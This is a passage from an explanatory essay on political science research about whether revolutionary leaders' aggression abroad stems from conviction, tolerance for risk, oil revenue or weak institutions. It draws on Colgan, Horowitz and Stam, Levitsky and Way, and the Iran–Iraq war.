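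Oil money is unusual in that a central government can easily keep all of it. A ruler who controls it can buy political support, and so depends less on what the public or the elite think of his foreign policy. Saddam Hussein fought Iran for eight years with little to show for it, then invaded Kuwait and lost, and still ruled Iraq until a foreign army removed him. Khomeini faced serious opposition at home when he refused Iraq's offer to settle the war in 1982, but he isolated his opponents and fought on for six more years. In Libya, Muammar Qadhafi fought on and off with Chad and backed insurgencies in at least 30 countries. Colgan found no evidence that anyone had ever lost power in an oil-exporting state because of his foreign adventures. (Libyans overthrew Qadhafi with NATO's help in 2011, the year after the article appeared, but in a revolt against his rule at home.)

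The cases alone are weak evidence that oil makes a difference, because dictators without oil can also survive military failure. Kim Il-sung invaded South Korea in 1950, failed to conquer it and ruled North Korea until he died in 1994. The comparison of rates across many countries is better evidence.

Oil also gives a ruler reasons to keep the peace. War can interrupt exports, encourage customers to look for other fuels and put foreign assets at risk, as when the United States froze Iran's assets during the hostage crisis that began in 1979. Hugo Chávez of Venezuela often threatened to stop selling oil to the United States but never did, and Colgan thinks this was probably because he needed the money. For a ruler with no great wish to fight, these incentives for peace may cancel out the extra freedom oil provides.

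The threshold probability, the chance of winning above which a ruler will fight, helps to explain why oil would matter so much more for revolutionaries. In an invented example, a revolutionary ruler values peace at 40, victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so he will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 40%. If oil money lets him stay in power after losing, so that defeat is worth 30 to him, the threshold falls to about 14%. Another ruler values peace and defeat the same way but victory at only 45, because he is content with things as they are. The same protection lowers his threshold from 89% to 67%, so he will still seldom find a war worth starting.

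Colgan checked whether oil might simply produce more revolutionary leaders. In developing countries, such leaders were in power for 15.8% of the years in oil-exporting states and 15.6% of the years elsewhere, which is practically the same. He also looked for a similar effect from copper, gold and other minerals and found no evidence of one. However, only seven years of data combined a revolutionary government with large mineral revenues, far too few to show that minerals have no effect. Oil may be special because state-owned companies run most of the industry, which puts the money directly in the ruler's hands. (In an AI company, control of the votes or of an automated workforce might protect a leader in a similar way.)

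### Personalist rule after a revolution

Some revolutionary leaders are very hard to remove even without oil. In *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict*, Colgan and Weeks (2014) argue that revolutions often produce personalist dictatorships, in which no party, army or council can restrain or remove the leader. Saddam Hussein and Qadhafi are examples. Other revolutions leave a ruling party or a group of senior figures with real power over the leader.

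Colgan and Weeks found that revolutions ending in personalist rule were significantly more likely than other revolutions to lead to international conflict. They argue that a revolution tends to bring an aggressive and risk-tolerant leader to power, and that personalist rule then removes the people who could restrain or punish him.

Colgan and Weeks also argue that personalist rule entrenches these leaders in office. A long tenure gives an aggressive leader more years in which to act, though it does not itself make any one year more dangerous. Loose constraints raise the danger in every year he rules, so the two effects multiply. As a hypothetical example, if escaping control led a leader to start 50% more disputes per year and kept him in office 50% longer, he would start 2.25 times as many disputes over his whole tenure as a leader who answered to a party or council.

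The two effects may also reinforce each other. A leader who expects to keep his job after a defeat has less to fear from starting a fight, and surviving one failure may teach him that he can survive another. Revolutionary regimes tend to last, although some are governed by strong parties rather than by one man.

Not all of this can be attributed to institutions, because revolutions do not end in personalist rule at random. A leader who wants to dominate neighbouring states may also want to dominate his comrades, and may break the party or pack the council with relatives to do so. Personalist rule would then partly reflect the kind of leader he already was. Personalist dictators may also start more disputes whether or not they came to power in a revolution. Still, leaders' willingness to take risks does not easily explain the difference between the two kinds of revolutionary government by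 itself, because on Colgan's account revolutions tend to select for that trait in both.

### Threats and perceptions between states

Walt offers a rival explanation, that much of the danger of war comes from how a revolution changes relations between states. He argues that governments respond to the "balance of threat", meaning how dangerous other states appear, given what they can do and what they seem to want. A revolution upsets that balance. Neighbours fear that the upheaval will spread to them, and they may also see the country's temporary disarray as a chance to attack. Since nobody knows much about the new rulers, everyone is more likely to misjudge their strength and intentions.

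Revolutionaries expect foreign governments to help the old regime return, and they may believe that people abroad are ready to follow their example. Revolutionaries and foreign governments can therefore both feel threatened and expect an easy victory at the same time. When France went to war with Austria in 1792, many revolutionaries expected the subjects of Europe's kings to welcome them, while many of their enemies thought the revolution had wrecked the French army. Both were badly wrong, and the fighting went on for most of the next 23 years.

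On this view, even a cautious revolutionary, surrounded by frightened neighbours and short of reliable information, might decide that it was safer to strike first. Iran's experience offers some support. Iraq attacked it in 1980, the year after the revolution, and Colgan acknowledges that Khomeini's government did not start the war, although it chose to prolong it.

Colgan replies that domestic and international causes can operate together, and that his theory does not exclude Walt's. He also points out that Walt considers revolutionary states more likely than others to be aggressive, though Walt rejects simple versions of that argument. The two differ in emphasis, with Colgan regarding domestic politics as an essential cause and Walt giving more weight to what happens between states.

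The evidence partly supports both Colgan's theory and Walt's. Colgan analysed pairs of states and found that states with revolutionary governments were more likely to be the aggressor in a dispute, as his theory predicts, and also more likely to be the defender, as Walt's account would suggest. Classifying a state as the aggressor does not explain why it acted. A frightened government that tries to push back a hostile neighbour may count as an aggressor in the data, because it too wants to change the situation by force.

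An explanation based only on threats has more trouble accounting for the effects of oil and personalist rule. A revolution in a country without oil should also alarm its neighbours and create uncertainty, yet the increase in disputes launched is much smaller there. Walt's defenders could answer that oil money for weapons makes a revolutionary government more threatening, and that outsiders find one man harder to predict than a committee. The debate is still open. According to *Revolutions and the International* (2015), theorists of revolution usually claim to take international dynamics into account but still treat them as a residual factor.

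### Separating the leader from the upheaval

If the upheaval itself causes the disputes, they should become less frequent as the country settles down and its neighbours learn what to expect, but if the leader causes them, the danger should last as long as he stays in power.

Colgan has tried to tell these apart by studying leaders more closely. *Measuring Revolution* (Colgan 2012) introduced a new version of the data, running to 2004, in which revolutionary leaders were younger than others, stayed in office longer and were more prone to international conflict. In a 2013 article, he defined revolutionary leaders as people who had personally helped transform their country by overthrowing or rejecting its main institutions. This definition moved attention from the government to the person, and Kim cites the article as evidence that leaders' personal attributes affect what their states do.

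In *Revolutionary Pathways*, Colgan and Lucas (2017) distinguish the revolutionary event, which disrupts existing relationships and creates uncertainty at home and abroad, from the new leader's administration, which is more willing to challenge the status quo and has publicly committed itself to new policies. They found that the event reduced economic growth for a short time, while the leader had a long-term effect on whether other states imposed economic sanctions on the country. Both altered the country's alliances. They concluded that whether leaders or events matter more depends on the outcome being studied.

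The study did not cover military disputes, so its results bear on the question only indirectly. Sanctions are the closest of its three outcomes to conflict, and the leader still had an effect on them years after the revolution. But other governments impose sanctions, so a long-lasting effect could mean either that revolutionary leaders keep behaving provocatively or that foreign governments keep distrusting them whatever they do.

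Kim used Colgan's data to study the mass killing of civilians by their own government. Between 1955 and 2004, revolutionary leaders were more likely than others to begin a genocide or a "politicide", the mass killing of people for their political allegiance. The risk was higher soon after the revolution, when turmoil might explain it, but also after the leader had been in power for 10 to 25 years, when the turmoil should have passed. Leaders who had seized power unconstitutionally without a revolution showed no significant increase, which matches what Colgan found for disputes.

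Kim also divided revolutionary leaders by ideology. Only those with an exclusionary ideology, one that places some group outside the community the state is meant to serve, had a significantly higher risk of committing mass killing. Few other results in this research distinguish revolutionaries by what they believed, and this one suggests that the content of a doctrine matters as well as the fact of having one. It does not prove that belief was the cause. Kim notes that revolutionary leaders also tend to command loyal and disciplined organizations, built during the struggle, that can kill on a large scale. Murdering civilians who cannot fight back is also a different kind of risk from confronting another army.

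Identity and emotion may be a better explanation than risk tolerance or weak institutions. In *The Foreign Policies of Revolutionary Leaders*, Van Orden (2019) proposes that they lead certain leaders to take gambles, and examines the idea through four case studies. Van Orden calls these a "plausibility probe", meaning that they test whether the idea is worth pursuing, not whether it is true.

### Russia, the Middle East and the small number of cases

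Russia is an important oil exporter that does not fit Colgan's theory. Boris Yeltsin came to power in 1990–91 through a revolution that ended Communist rule, yet his government was not much more aggressive towards other states than the Soviet Union had been in its last years. Colgan argues that the usual causes of revolutionary aggression were missing. The movement behind Yeltsin wanted to spread power more widely, so it neither selected a warlike leader nor removed the limits on him. Many revolutionaries also accuse the old regime of giving in to the United States and other foreign powers. In Russia the old regime had been America's chief opponent, so rejecting it meant seeking better relations abroad.

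This is a reasonable explanation, but Colgan supplied it after seeing the result, and the facts fit it imperfectly. He grants that Yeltsin's government was quite centralized, and even autocratic by Western standards. In 1993 Yeltsin had tanks fire on the parliament building and then won approval for a constitution that gave the president wide powers. The following year he took the gamble of going to war in Chechnya, but that war is left out of a count of disputes between states because Chechnya was legally part of Russia. The exception still suggests that a revolution can bring a leader to power without making him aggressive abroad, and that the aims of the movement behind him may be part of the reason.

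The number of cases is small, especially for the most striking result. The data contain 125 years of revolutionary government in oil-exporting states, but these come from a handful of countries, and one leader, such as Qadhafi, often accounts for many of them. Because successive years under the same leader are not independent, the data hold much less information than 125 separate cases would, and Colgan advises caution. When he repeated the analysis leaving out the important countries one at a time, including Iraq and Iran, the results did not change materially. So no single country produces the pattern, although two or three together might.

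Most of the oil exporters are in the Middle East, where revolutionary governments have also been unusually common, so the region's many rivalries and frequent outside intervention might explain the apparent effect of oil and revolution. Colgan gives several reasons to doubt this. His models adjust for regional differences, and the revolutionary oil exporters stand out even among their neighbours. Kuwait, for example, has plenty of oil but has been far less aggressive than Libya. He also sees no theoretical reason why oil should affect politics differently in the Middle East, and he points to similar dynamics that seem to be at work in Venezuela, Congo and Sudan.

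His most detailed example from outside the region is Venezuela, where Chávez mobilized forces against Colombia in 2008, as the theory would predict. But this happened after the period covered by the data, and an example picked because it fits the theory is weaker evidence than one selected by the coding rules. The regional adjustment supports his conclusion better, though it can only remove differences that affect all Middle Eastern states in roughly the same way. It would not remove the effect of a rivalry specific to Iraq and Iran, for instance.

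Later work has extended these findings more than it has tested them independently. Kim relied on Colgan's classification of leaders, and Colgan wrote or co-wrote most of the other quantitative studies. If his rules misclassify some governments, the same errors could appear in all of these studies. His checks on borderline cases reduce this concern, since he reached the same conclusions whether he counted all of the ambiguous governments as revolutionary or none of them. The evidence is strongest for the small difference between revolutionary and ordinary states without oil, which is based on many more countries than the large difference among oil exporters.

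## Whether the statistics show conviction or tolerance for risk

Colgan recorded what leaders did, not what they believed, so his results could reflect conviction, boldness or a mixture. The two traits occur together so often that a study can't separate them without measuring at least one directly, a problem statisticians call confounding.

Suppose, as an invented example, that bold leaders start a dispute in 30% of years and cautious leaders in 10%, whatever their beliefs. If 20% of ordinary leaders are bold, compared with 40% of those who seize power and change little, and 80% of revolutionaries, these groups will start disputes in 14%, 18% and 26% of years respectively. This is roughly the pattern Colgan found. But the numbers would be exactly the same if the difference came from conviction instead of boldness, so more data of this kind would not help. To tell the two explanations apart,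 a researcher needs leaders who have one trait without the other.

Colgan's rules exclude some of the leaders who would be most useful for separating conviction from tolerance for risk. Salvador Allende, a Marxist whom Chileans elected president in 1970, set out to change who owned the country's industry. He had conviction but had never fought for power, and an elected leader cannot count as a revolutionary in Colgan's data, however radical he is. Leaders who once took up arms but had no great plan for society are easier to study.

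### Former rebels in office

In *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders* (2014), Horowitz and Stam recorded the backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state who held office between 1875 and 2004. They concluded that former rebels were among the leaders most likely to start disputes and wars. The figures below come from their 2012 working paper of the same title.

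A leader counted as a former rebel if he had taken part in a rebel movement or a coup at any time before taking office. In most decades, 20% to 30% of leaders met this definition. They include Charles de Gaulle and other veterans of the wartime resistance to Germany, as well as Fidel Castro and Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire. Castro spent half a century building communism, while Mobutu is remembered mainly for looting his country. A rebel past is therefore a poor guide to what a leader believes, which makes it more useful for separating tolerance for risk from conviction.

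Horowitz and Stam estimated the probability that each leader would start a militarized dispute in each year up to 2001. They adjusted for the country's power, its type of government, the leader's age and time in office, and whether other states had recently challenged the country. A rebel past raised the yearly probability from about 11% to 17%, an increase of 58% before rounding. Military service without combat had almost the same effect, an increase of 55%, and leaders with both had a 24% yearly chance of starting a dispute.

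The evidence on wars is weaker. In the working paper's main model, former rebels seemed more likely to start wars, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. It became statistically significant when Horowitz and Stam stopped adjusting for whether the leader had won or lost earlier wars, and also in a version with more control variables. Wars are rare, so such estimates can easily change with the choice of model.

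Ellis and colleagues attribute former rebels' behaviour both to the boldness it takes to rebel and to what rebels learn from succeeding. If that lesson were the main cause, leaders who had won a rebellion should start more disputes than leaders who had lost one and come to power some other way. But in the raw figures, those who had lost started disputes in 36% of the years observed, compared with 24% for those who had won. Few leaders had lost a rebellion, and once Horowitz and Stam adjusted for other factors, neither winning nor losing made a significant difference. There is therefore little sign that victory made rebels more likely to start disputes. There is some evidence that it made them more likely to start wars, since leaders who had won a rebel war were over 50% more likely than others to start a war. Past success may matter most when the stakes are high, perhaps because it makes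 leaders overconfident.

Starting disputes may also be a poor measure of risk tolerance. Horowitz and Stam cite a survey of retired American officers in which those who had seen combat were less sensitive to risk than the others, but stricter about when force was justified. Among heads of state, combat veterans were no more likely than civilians to start disputes, except in harsh autocracies and military regimes. Someone can be comfortable with danger and still think that most wars are wrong or foolish, and a leader who starts many disputes may be cautious and choose only weak opponents. Horowitz and Stam acknowledge that if the leaders who start the most disputes also tend to win them, their behaviour is less risky than it looks.

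### Rebels and revolutionaries in the same model

In an appendix, Horowitz and Stam examined whether former rebels started disputes only because of the circumstances in which they tend to take power. They added Colgan's list of revolutionary leaders to their analysis. They also included whether the leader had entered office irregularly (by a coup, for example) and whether the country had been in a civil war in the previous five years. The table converts their estimates into odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A figure of 2 means that the characteristic doubles the odds of starting a dispute, with the others held constant.

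| Characteristic | Effect on the odds of starting a dispute | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Former rebel | 1.44 | 1.11 to 1.87 |
| Revolutionary leader | 2.41 | 1.78 to 3.25 |
| Irregular entry into office | 0.78 | 0.59 to 1.02 |
| Civil war in the last five years | 2.10 | 1.74 to 2.54 |

A rebel past still raises the odds among leaders who never carried out a revolution. This suggests that something besides a radical programme matters, and risk tolerance is the obvious candidate. But being a revolutionary has a larger effect, even with a rebel past held constant. Combining the effects, an ordinary coup-maker (a former rebel who came to power irregularly but did not carry out a revolution) has odds only about 12% higher than a leader with none of these characteristics. For a revolutionary who came to power in the same way, the odds are about 2.7 times as high. Colgan's own comparison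 of revolutionaries with others who took power by force also suggested that radical aims are important.

The first row reflects some conviction as well as risk tolerance, since many people rebel because they believe in a cause. The second row probably reflects some risk tolerance as well as conviction, because "former rebel" is a crude measure of risk tolerance. It counts a junior officer who joined a coup on its last day the same as a guerrilla who spent ten years in the mountains. Adjusting for it removes only part of the difference in boldness, and if revolutionaries are the boldest rebels, the rest will appear in the second row. Revolutionaries have also usually destroyed the institutions that could restrain them, and neither row separates the effect of that from the effect of belief.

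Horowitz and Stam found no significant difference between very autocratic countries and others in how much a rebel past matters. If weak restraint explained the behaviour of former rebels, a rebel past should matter more in very autocratic countries, where fewer people can stop the leader. They did find a difference for combat veterans, who were more likely to start disputes in such countries. So the boldness of former rebels, if that is what it is, seems to appear even where institutions are fairly strong. The test is coarse, since it only divides countries into extreme autocracies and all others.

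Fear among neighbouring states does not easily explain the rebel effect either. In an analysis of pairs of states, Horowitz and Stam found that other countries were somewhat less likely to start disputes with a former rebel than with another leader. Colgan, by contrast, had found that revolutionary governments were more likely to be targets. Revolutions seem to alarm foreign governments in a way that a leader's rebel past does not, so some of the extra disputes under revolutionaries may reflect their neighbours' reactions. However, the effect of a rebel past on starting disputes was also weaker in the analysis of pairs, at about 20% higher odds, and was not significant by the usual standard.

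### Whether dangerous countries get dangerous leaders

Countries with violent politics and hostile neighbours produce more rebels, and they probably also get into more disputes whoever is in charge. Voters or party elders who expect a war may choose a leader with experience of fighting. In either case, the danger would have existed before the leader took office.

Horowitz and Stam tried to rule this out in several ways. When they compared each country only with itself at other times, the odds of starting a dispute were still 38% higher under a former rebel, compared with 62% in their main model. They also looked at only those countries that had not been in a dispute for five years, where nobody had much reason to choose a leader for war. The odds there were about 46% higher under a former rebel, but the estimate fell just short of statistical significance.

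The most convincing method is to study the successors of leaders who died in office of natural causes. It comes from the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, who had used it to study whether national leaders affect economic growth. The timing of such a death has nothing to do with the threats facing the country, and the successor is often a deputy whom nobody had seriously examined for the top job. Harry Truman, for example, became president in April 1945 because Franklin Roosevelt died, not because the country had decided it needed a different kind of leader. In the data, 183 leaders had died this way, and Horowitz and Stam analysed successors who took over through the regular process.

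Among these successors, those with military service but no combat experience were still more likely to start disputes. For former rebels the effect disappeared, and the estimate was slightly negative. Horowitz and Stam say they expected this, because the method excludes nearly all former rebels, who seldom take office as the constitutional deputy of a leader who dies naturally. The result is too imprecise to count against their finding about rebels. Its 95% confidence interval runs from less than half to about 1.7 times the odds for other leaders, which just includes the effect found in the main model. The best available method for isolating a leader's influence therefore supports the finding about leaders who served but never fought, and provides almost no evidence about rebels. It would be even less useful for studying revolutionaries, because Colgan's definition requires them to have come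 to power irregularly.

Even a random change of leader would show only that the person matters, not which traits made the difference.

### Scores for risk and for willingness to use force

Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis expanded the data into LEAD (Leader Experience and Attribute Descriptions), which covers family, education and occupation as well as military life. They used it in *Why Leaders Fight* (2015), which argues that leaders' earlier lives shape both their beliefs and their tolerance for risk. In *He Who Lets Slip the Dogs of War*, a review of the book, Serwer (2016) reports that the attributes that raised the risk of war included a past in rebellion or a coup, military service without combat, and greater age, while education, childhood poverty and birth order mattered less.

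The researchers combined such attributes into an index that runs from 0 for the most risk-averse leaders to 100 for the most risk-acceptant. UVA Magazine's *Fight or Flight* used Mao Zedong and Ayatollah Khomeini to illustrate it. Both were revolutionaries as well as risk-takers, so the index would need to distinguish their conviction from their tolerance for risk. The magazine listed Khomeini's early study of the Quran among his key prior experiences, which helps explain how he came to hold his beliefs but is weak evidence of his attitude to risk.

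The index is also narrower than its name suggests. The University of Pennsylvania's *Political Science Prof at Penn Explores 'Why Leaders Fight'* describes a scale of both risk aversion and propensity for violence, which the researchers tested by checking whether it predicted aggressive use of the military. A high score means that people with similar lives have often used force, but they might not take other kinds of risk.

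José Figueres Ferrer of Costa Rica led a successful rebellion in 1948, which gives him the background of a high-risk leader, and then abolished his country's army. Serwer reports that the book treats the abolition as a different kind of risk, taken to preserve peace. If so, Figueres's risk tolerance helps to explain why he was willing to do something so drastic, but we need his beliefs to explain why he disarmed his country instead of invading a neighbour. Conviction could likewise affect which gambles appeal to many leaders, even if risk tolerance affects how large a gamble they will accept.

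Serwer finds the book's evidence persuasive but has several objections. In its data, Franjo Tudjman of Croatia is responsible for starting the Bosnian war and Slobodan Milošević of Serbia largely escapes blame, though Serwer thinks Milošević deserves a good deal of it. Serwer also thinks the book should have dealt with Daniel Kahneman's work on how people perceive risk. That objection is important because Kahneman and other psychologists found that the same person will often avoid a gamble when he stands to gain and accept one when he faces a loss. A revolutionary who regards the existing order as an intolerable loss might therefore take great risks because of that belief, and so appear tolerant of risk, without being unusually bold in the rest of his life.

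Carter and Smith (2020), in *A Framework for Measuring Leaders' Willingness to Use Force*, took a different approach. They treated hawkishness, meaning a general willingness to use military force, as something nobody can observe directly but which leaves traces in a person's life. Their method resembles the marking of an exam, in which each question gives some information about a student's ability. Here the "questions" are characteristics such as having served in the army, joined a rebellion or entered office irregularly. The model for leader i and characteristic j is:

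Probability of having the characteristic = 1 / (1 + e^(−βⱼ(θᵢ − αⱼ)))

The leader's hawkishness is θ. Only very hawkish leaders are likely to have a characteristic with a high α, and a leader whose θ equals α has a 50% probability of having it. A characteristic with a high β separates hawks sharply from doves. Carter and Smith fixed the direction of the scale by specifying in advance that Adolf Hitler was a hawk and the Dalai Lama a dove, and then estimated scores for all national leaders from 1875 to 2004.

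The measure does predict conflict. *Leaders and War*, a textbook chapter that draws on research presented in 2026, applies it to a different conflict dataset and finds that the yearly chance of starting a conflict rises from about 3% for the most dovish leader to 6% for the most hawkish. The most hawkish is Georgios Kondylis, a Greek general who took part in coups, and his career is a reason not to treat the score as a measure of conviction. He was consistently willing to use force, but he changed the cause he used it for. After making his name as a republican, he overthrew the government in 1935 to bring back the king.

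Carter and Smith's preferred version also includes information about leaders' politics and psychology, but according to their appendix, they had data on ideology for only 1,199 of their 2,965 leaders, on party positions for 398 and on psychological style for 42. Adding these data barely changed the model's estimates from the eleven facts about military and rebel background, so for most leaders the score is still largely a summary of a military biography. Where information about beliefs does exist, the model combines it with everything else into a single number, which is sensible for predicting wars but makes the score useless for telling whether conviction or boldness is responsible.

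Two of the four versions also include facts with no obvious connection to hawkishness, such as whether a leader was a lawyer, an orphan or divorced. Carter and Smith decided whether some of these counted for or against hawkishness by checking how they correlated with starting disputes. Those two versions therefore already use some information about the outcome they are meant to predict, which makes their success in predicting disputes less impressive. The preferred version does not use these items.

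A stable trait may explain little without the leader's circumstances. Carter's later study of international crises, *The Relationships between Political Survival and Crisis Initiation Differ for Hawks and Doves*, found that hawkishness and the wish to stay in office together could account for the pattern of who started crises, but neither could alone. The same leader may behave differently when his job is safe than when he is about to lose it, and a score based on his youth cannot capture that difference.

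### Measuring belief itself

To separate conviction from risk tolerance, researchers need a measure of belief that does not depend on how a leader came to power. *Identifying Ideologues* (Herre 2023) provides part of such a measure. Its dataset classifies the chief executives of 182 countries as leftist, centrist, rightist or non-ideological in each year from 1945, or from independence, to 2020. Because the classification does not depend on a leader's route to power, an elected Marxist and a Marxist guerrilla can both count as leftist.

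Former rebels without an ideology are especially useful because a researcher could compare them with ideological former rebels who entered office in similar ways. If both groups started disputes equally often, boldness would seem the better explanation. If the ideologues started more, that would be evidence for conviction, although they might also be bolder. Adding leaders such as Allende, who had an ideology but no rebel past, would show whether belief matters in leaders who had not taken the earlier risk of rebelling.

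However, such labels record the direction of a leader's beliefs but not their strength, which is what matters here. A mild social democrat and Pol Pot, for example, both count as left. Herre's categories also concern economic policy, so they are a poor guide to leaders whose cause was mainly religious or national, such as Khomeini.

The political psychologist Margaret Hermann developed a method that comes closer to measuring strength of conviction. Researchers count certain kinds of words and phrases in a leader's interviews and press conferences to score traits such as self-confidence, distrust of others, need for power and the belief that one can control events. Some of these traits are close to conviction or overconfidence, and a low score for "conceptual complexity", the ability to see shades of grey, is close to dogmatism. Horowitz and Stam cite work by Hermann and Paul Kowert which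 found that personality affects how much risk people accept. They also cite Maryann Gallagher, who found that leaders who sought excitement and were open to new experiences behaved more riskily in office. Both findings support the view that temperament matters, but neither shows whether belief affects risk-taking once temperament is held constant.

Leaders choose the words of their speeches for an audience. A revolutionary with doubts will seldom voice them to his followers, so he may sound more certain than he is. Unscripted answers are better evidence, but they are rare for dictators and for most leaders before broadcasting.

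Kim's finding about exclusionary ideologies and mass killing comes closest to comparing leaders who differ in belief but share a background. The leaders Kim grouped by ideology had all carried out revolutions, so they had taken similar risks. Risk tolerance alone does not easily explain why the groups differed in mass killing, unless exclusionary movements also attract bolder people.

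## Case histories of committed and pragmatic leaders

Case histories can supply some details that statistics leave out, such as what a leader expected when he made a choice, who argued against him, and what he did once he turned out to be wrong. The best evidence dates from the time of the decision. For example, the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Saddam Hussein and His Advisers Discussing Iraq's Decision to Go to War* (1980) is the transcript of a meeting held six days before Iraq invaded Iran. For most decisions, historians have to rely on later accounts by people who already knew the outcome and often wanted to blame someone else.

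### Why new revolutionary governments make powerful enemies

Revolutionary governments usually start out weak. In October 1917 the Bolsheviks had almost no forces outside Russia's major cities, and in 1979 Iran's revolutionaries had only a badly trained militia. A ruler who mainly wanted to survive would look for allies, as Sukarno did in newly independent Indonesia when he tried to bring nationalists, Marxists and religious conservatives into one coalition. Most revolutionaries instead confiscate property, attack established ways of life or try to spread the revolution abroad. *Revolution and Dictatorship* (Levitsky and Way, 2022) tries to explain why they take such risks and why so many of them survive.

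Levitsky and Way's opening chapter, *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, defines a revolution as the violent overthrow of a regime by a mass movement from outside the state, followed by an attempt to transform society. This definition is narrower than Colgan's and leaves out Hitler, who took office legally, and Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt, who was already an army officer. Levitsky and Way began with 355 autocracies since 1900, then checked another 219 autocratic leaders who had lasted less than a year, in case they had missed governments that collapsed almost at once. They found 20 revolutionary autocracies. Of these, 71% survived for at least 30 years, compared with 19% of other autocracies.

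Levitsky and Way attribute the difference to what happens after the revolutionaries' first radical measures. These measures provoke enemies at home and abroad, and 17 of the 20 revolutions led to a civil or foreign war. A government that survives the war comes out much stronger. Its leaders close ranks because defection looks like treason, it builds a large army led by fellow revolutionaries, and it uses the emergency to destroy rival parties, landowners and churches. In June 1941, after ignoring repeated warnings of a German invasion, Stalin withdrew to his country house. His colleagues did not remove him, although according to one account those who came to see him found him sitting in the dark, apparently expecting arrest.

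Revolutionary governments in four small, exposed countries lost power in wars. Finland's lasted 11 weeks in 1918, and Hungary's lasted about four months in 1919 before Romanian troops overthrew it with Allied backing. The Khmer Rouge in Cambodia provoked a war with Vietnam and lost it. The Taliban in Afghanistan refused to break with al-Qaeda after the September 2001 attacks, and an American invasion drove them from power.

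The governments of Algeria, Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau also began with radical reforms, but dropped or softened many of them to avoid a fight. Bolivia's leaders had no superpower to protect them from the United States, and they gave up radical policies as soon as it was expedient. They avoided a destructive war but never built a loyal army or a united leadership, and a coup removed them after 12 years. Guinea-Bissau's regime lasted 25 years and survived several attempted coups before it fell. Algeria's still survives, despite a civil war in the 1990s.

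Three of the 20 governments took the accommodating path, and all three lasted more than a decade. Of the other 17, four soon suffered military defeat. The sample is tiny, but accommodation seems to have been the safer choice for a leader who cared about the next few years, even though radical regimes that survived their wars usually lasted longer.

Levitsky and Way conclude that a simple desire for power cannot explain the radical measures, which counts against Wintrobe's account of totalitarian rulers as power maximizers. They often attribute the measures to ideology, which they think works in two ways. People who are sure that history or God is on their side will give up short-term safety for the cause. Shared doctrine also distorts their view of the world, so that they think radical strategies are inevitable or bound to succeed. In the threshold model, conviction raises the value of success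 and makes leaders overestimate its probability.

This conclusion calls for caution for three reasons. A government counts as revolutionary only if it tried to transform society, so every case on the list took large risks by definition. Levitsky and Way also give some of the credit to individual leaders who were unusually strong-willed and tolerant of risk, which again makes it hard to tell boldness from belief. In Vietnam, General Secretary Le Duan pressed for an all-out effort to win the South, while other Communist leaders wanted to develop the North first. They shared a doctrine, so doctrine alone cannot explain why he wanted the larger gamble. Foreign support also matters, since Soviet protection made Cuba's confrontation with the United States less dangerous for Castro, although he ignored Soviet advice when he tried to export revolution to Latin America.

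The link between belief and survival is weaker still. Mexico's revolutionaries had no shared ideology, yet their regime lasted 85 years, longer than any other on the list. A 2023 review of *Revolution and Dictatorship* points out that only six of the regimes fully developed all the strengths Levitsky and Way describe, and that five of the six were communist and the other was nearly so. Most of Eastern Europe's communist governments developed the same strengths without a revolution of their own, but Levitsky and Way left them out because they were under foreign control. Communist methods of rule may therefore explain part of what the theory attributes to revolution.

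### Khomeini's invasion of Iraq

In May 1982, twenty months after Iraq invaded, Iran recaptured the port of Khorramshahr. On 20 June Saddam Hussein announced that his troops were leaving Iranian soil and that he was ready to negotiate. Ayatollah Khomeini could have ended the war with nearly all of Iran's territory recovered, but his government demanded Saddam's overthrow and reparations of as much as $150 billion. TIME's *Will Khomeini invade Iraq in order to topple Saddam Hussein?* reported that Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, the speaker of parliament, offered to drop the reparations if Iraq became an Islamic republic. The offer may have been partly propaganda, but it put an Islamic republic in Iraq ahead of an enormous sum of money.

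Iran's leaders disagreed about whether to invade Iraq. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Iraq vii. Iran-Iraq War*, the opponents included the military leadership, the prime minister and the president, Ali Khamenei. They argued that the army was not capable of such an offensive and that the loss of life and political damage would be too great. Many commanders of the Revolutionary Guards, the force the new regime had created to protect itself, thought zealous fighters could win with unconventional tactics. Supporters of an invasion also expected Shiites in southern Iraq to rise up and help.

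The offensive began on 13 July, with about 100,000 men advancing towards Basra. CSIS's *Phase Three*, a military history of this part of the war, estimates that Iraq had nearly four times as much air power as Iran and three times as much working armour and artillery. Iraqi soldiers were now defending their own country from behind massive earth walls. Iran attacked three times in three weeks and failed each time, losing 20,000 to 30,000 men killed or critically wounded and at least a fifth of its equipment. Iraq's Shiites did not revolt. Despite growing criticism from its own officers, Iran launched two more offensives that autumn, and neither achieved much.

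Faith in sacrifice seems to have affected both Iran's decision to invade and how it fought. CSIS describes unit commanders so determined to reach their objective or die that they often had no alternative plan. Iran's victories earlier in 1982 had apparently convinced Khomeini that such tactics worked, and the regime kept rewarding loyalty and belief over military skill. Some leaders regarded the disaster at Basra as a success because it had drawn Iraq into a war of attrition that they thought Iraq could not sustain.

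Khomeini's own view in 1982 is less clear. IranWire describes him as uncertain about the advantages and drawbacks of entering Iraq until senior officials persuaded him, with the Guards playing a decisive role. CSIS doubts that he was reluctant, noting that reports of his reluctance emerged in 1988, when Iran was losing. It adds that in the violent politics of mid-1982, nobody around Khomeini could have felt safe advising moderation. If officials did persuade him, the case is better evidence about the Guards' convictions than about his own.

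Supporters of the invasion also had a defensive argument. They feared that Saddam would use a ceasefire to regroup and attack again when Iranians were less willing to fight (Farhi, 2010, *New Hardships Intensify Debate over Iran-Iraq War*). His invasion of Kuwait in 1990 made this fear look reasonable. On this view, Iran's leaders gambled because they thought the peace on offer would not last, and a leader with no ideology might have thought the same. But the defensive argument does not explain why they set out to overthrow a government when they lacked the means, a mismatch that Iranian politicians were still arguing about in 2010.

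Saddam's own invasion in 1980 makes it harder to blame conviction for the wishful thinking. He had mostly material and strategic aims, including control of a disputed waterway, Iran's oil province and military dominance in the Gulf. He expected the Arab minority in that province to support his troops, just as Khomeini would later expect Iraq's Shiites to support his, and he was just as wrong. CSIS does find a difference in what happened next, judging that Iraq's secular leaders adapted to failure much more pragmatically than Iran's religious ones did. This suggests that conviction may have less effect on whether a leader gambles than on how long he persists after the gamble has failed. (Saddam was not always so flexible, however. In 1991 he refused to leave Kuwait even after the bombing had started.)

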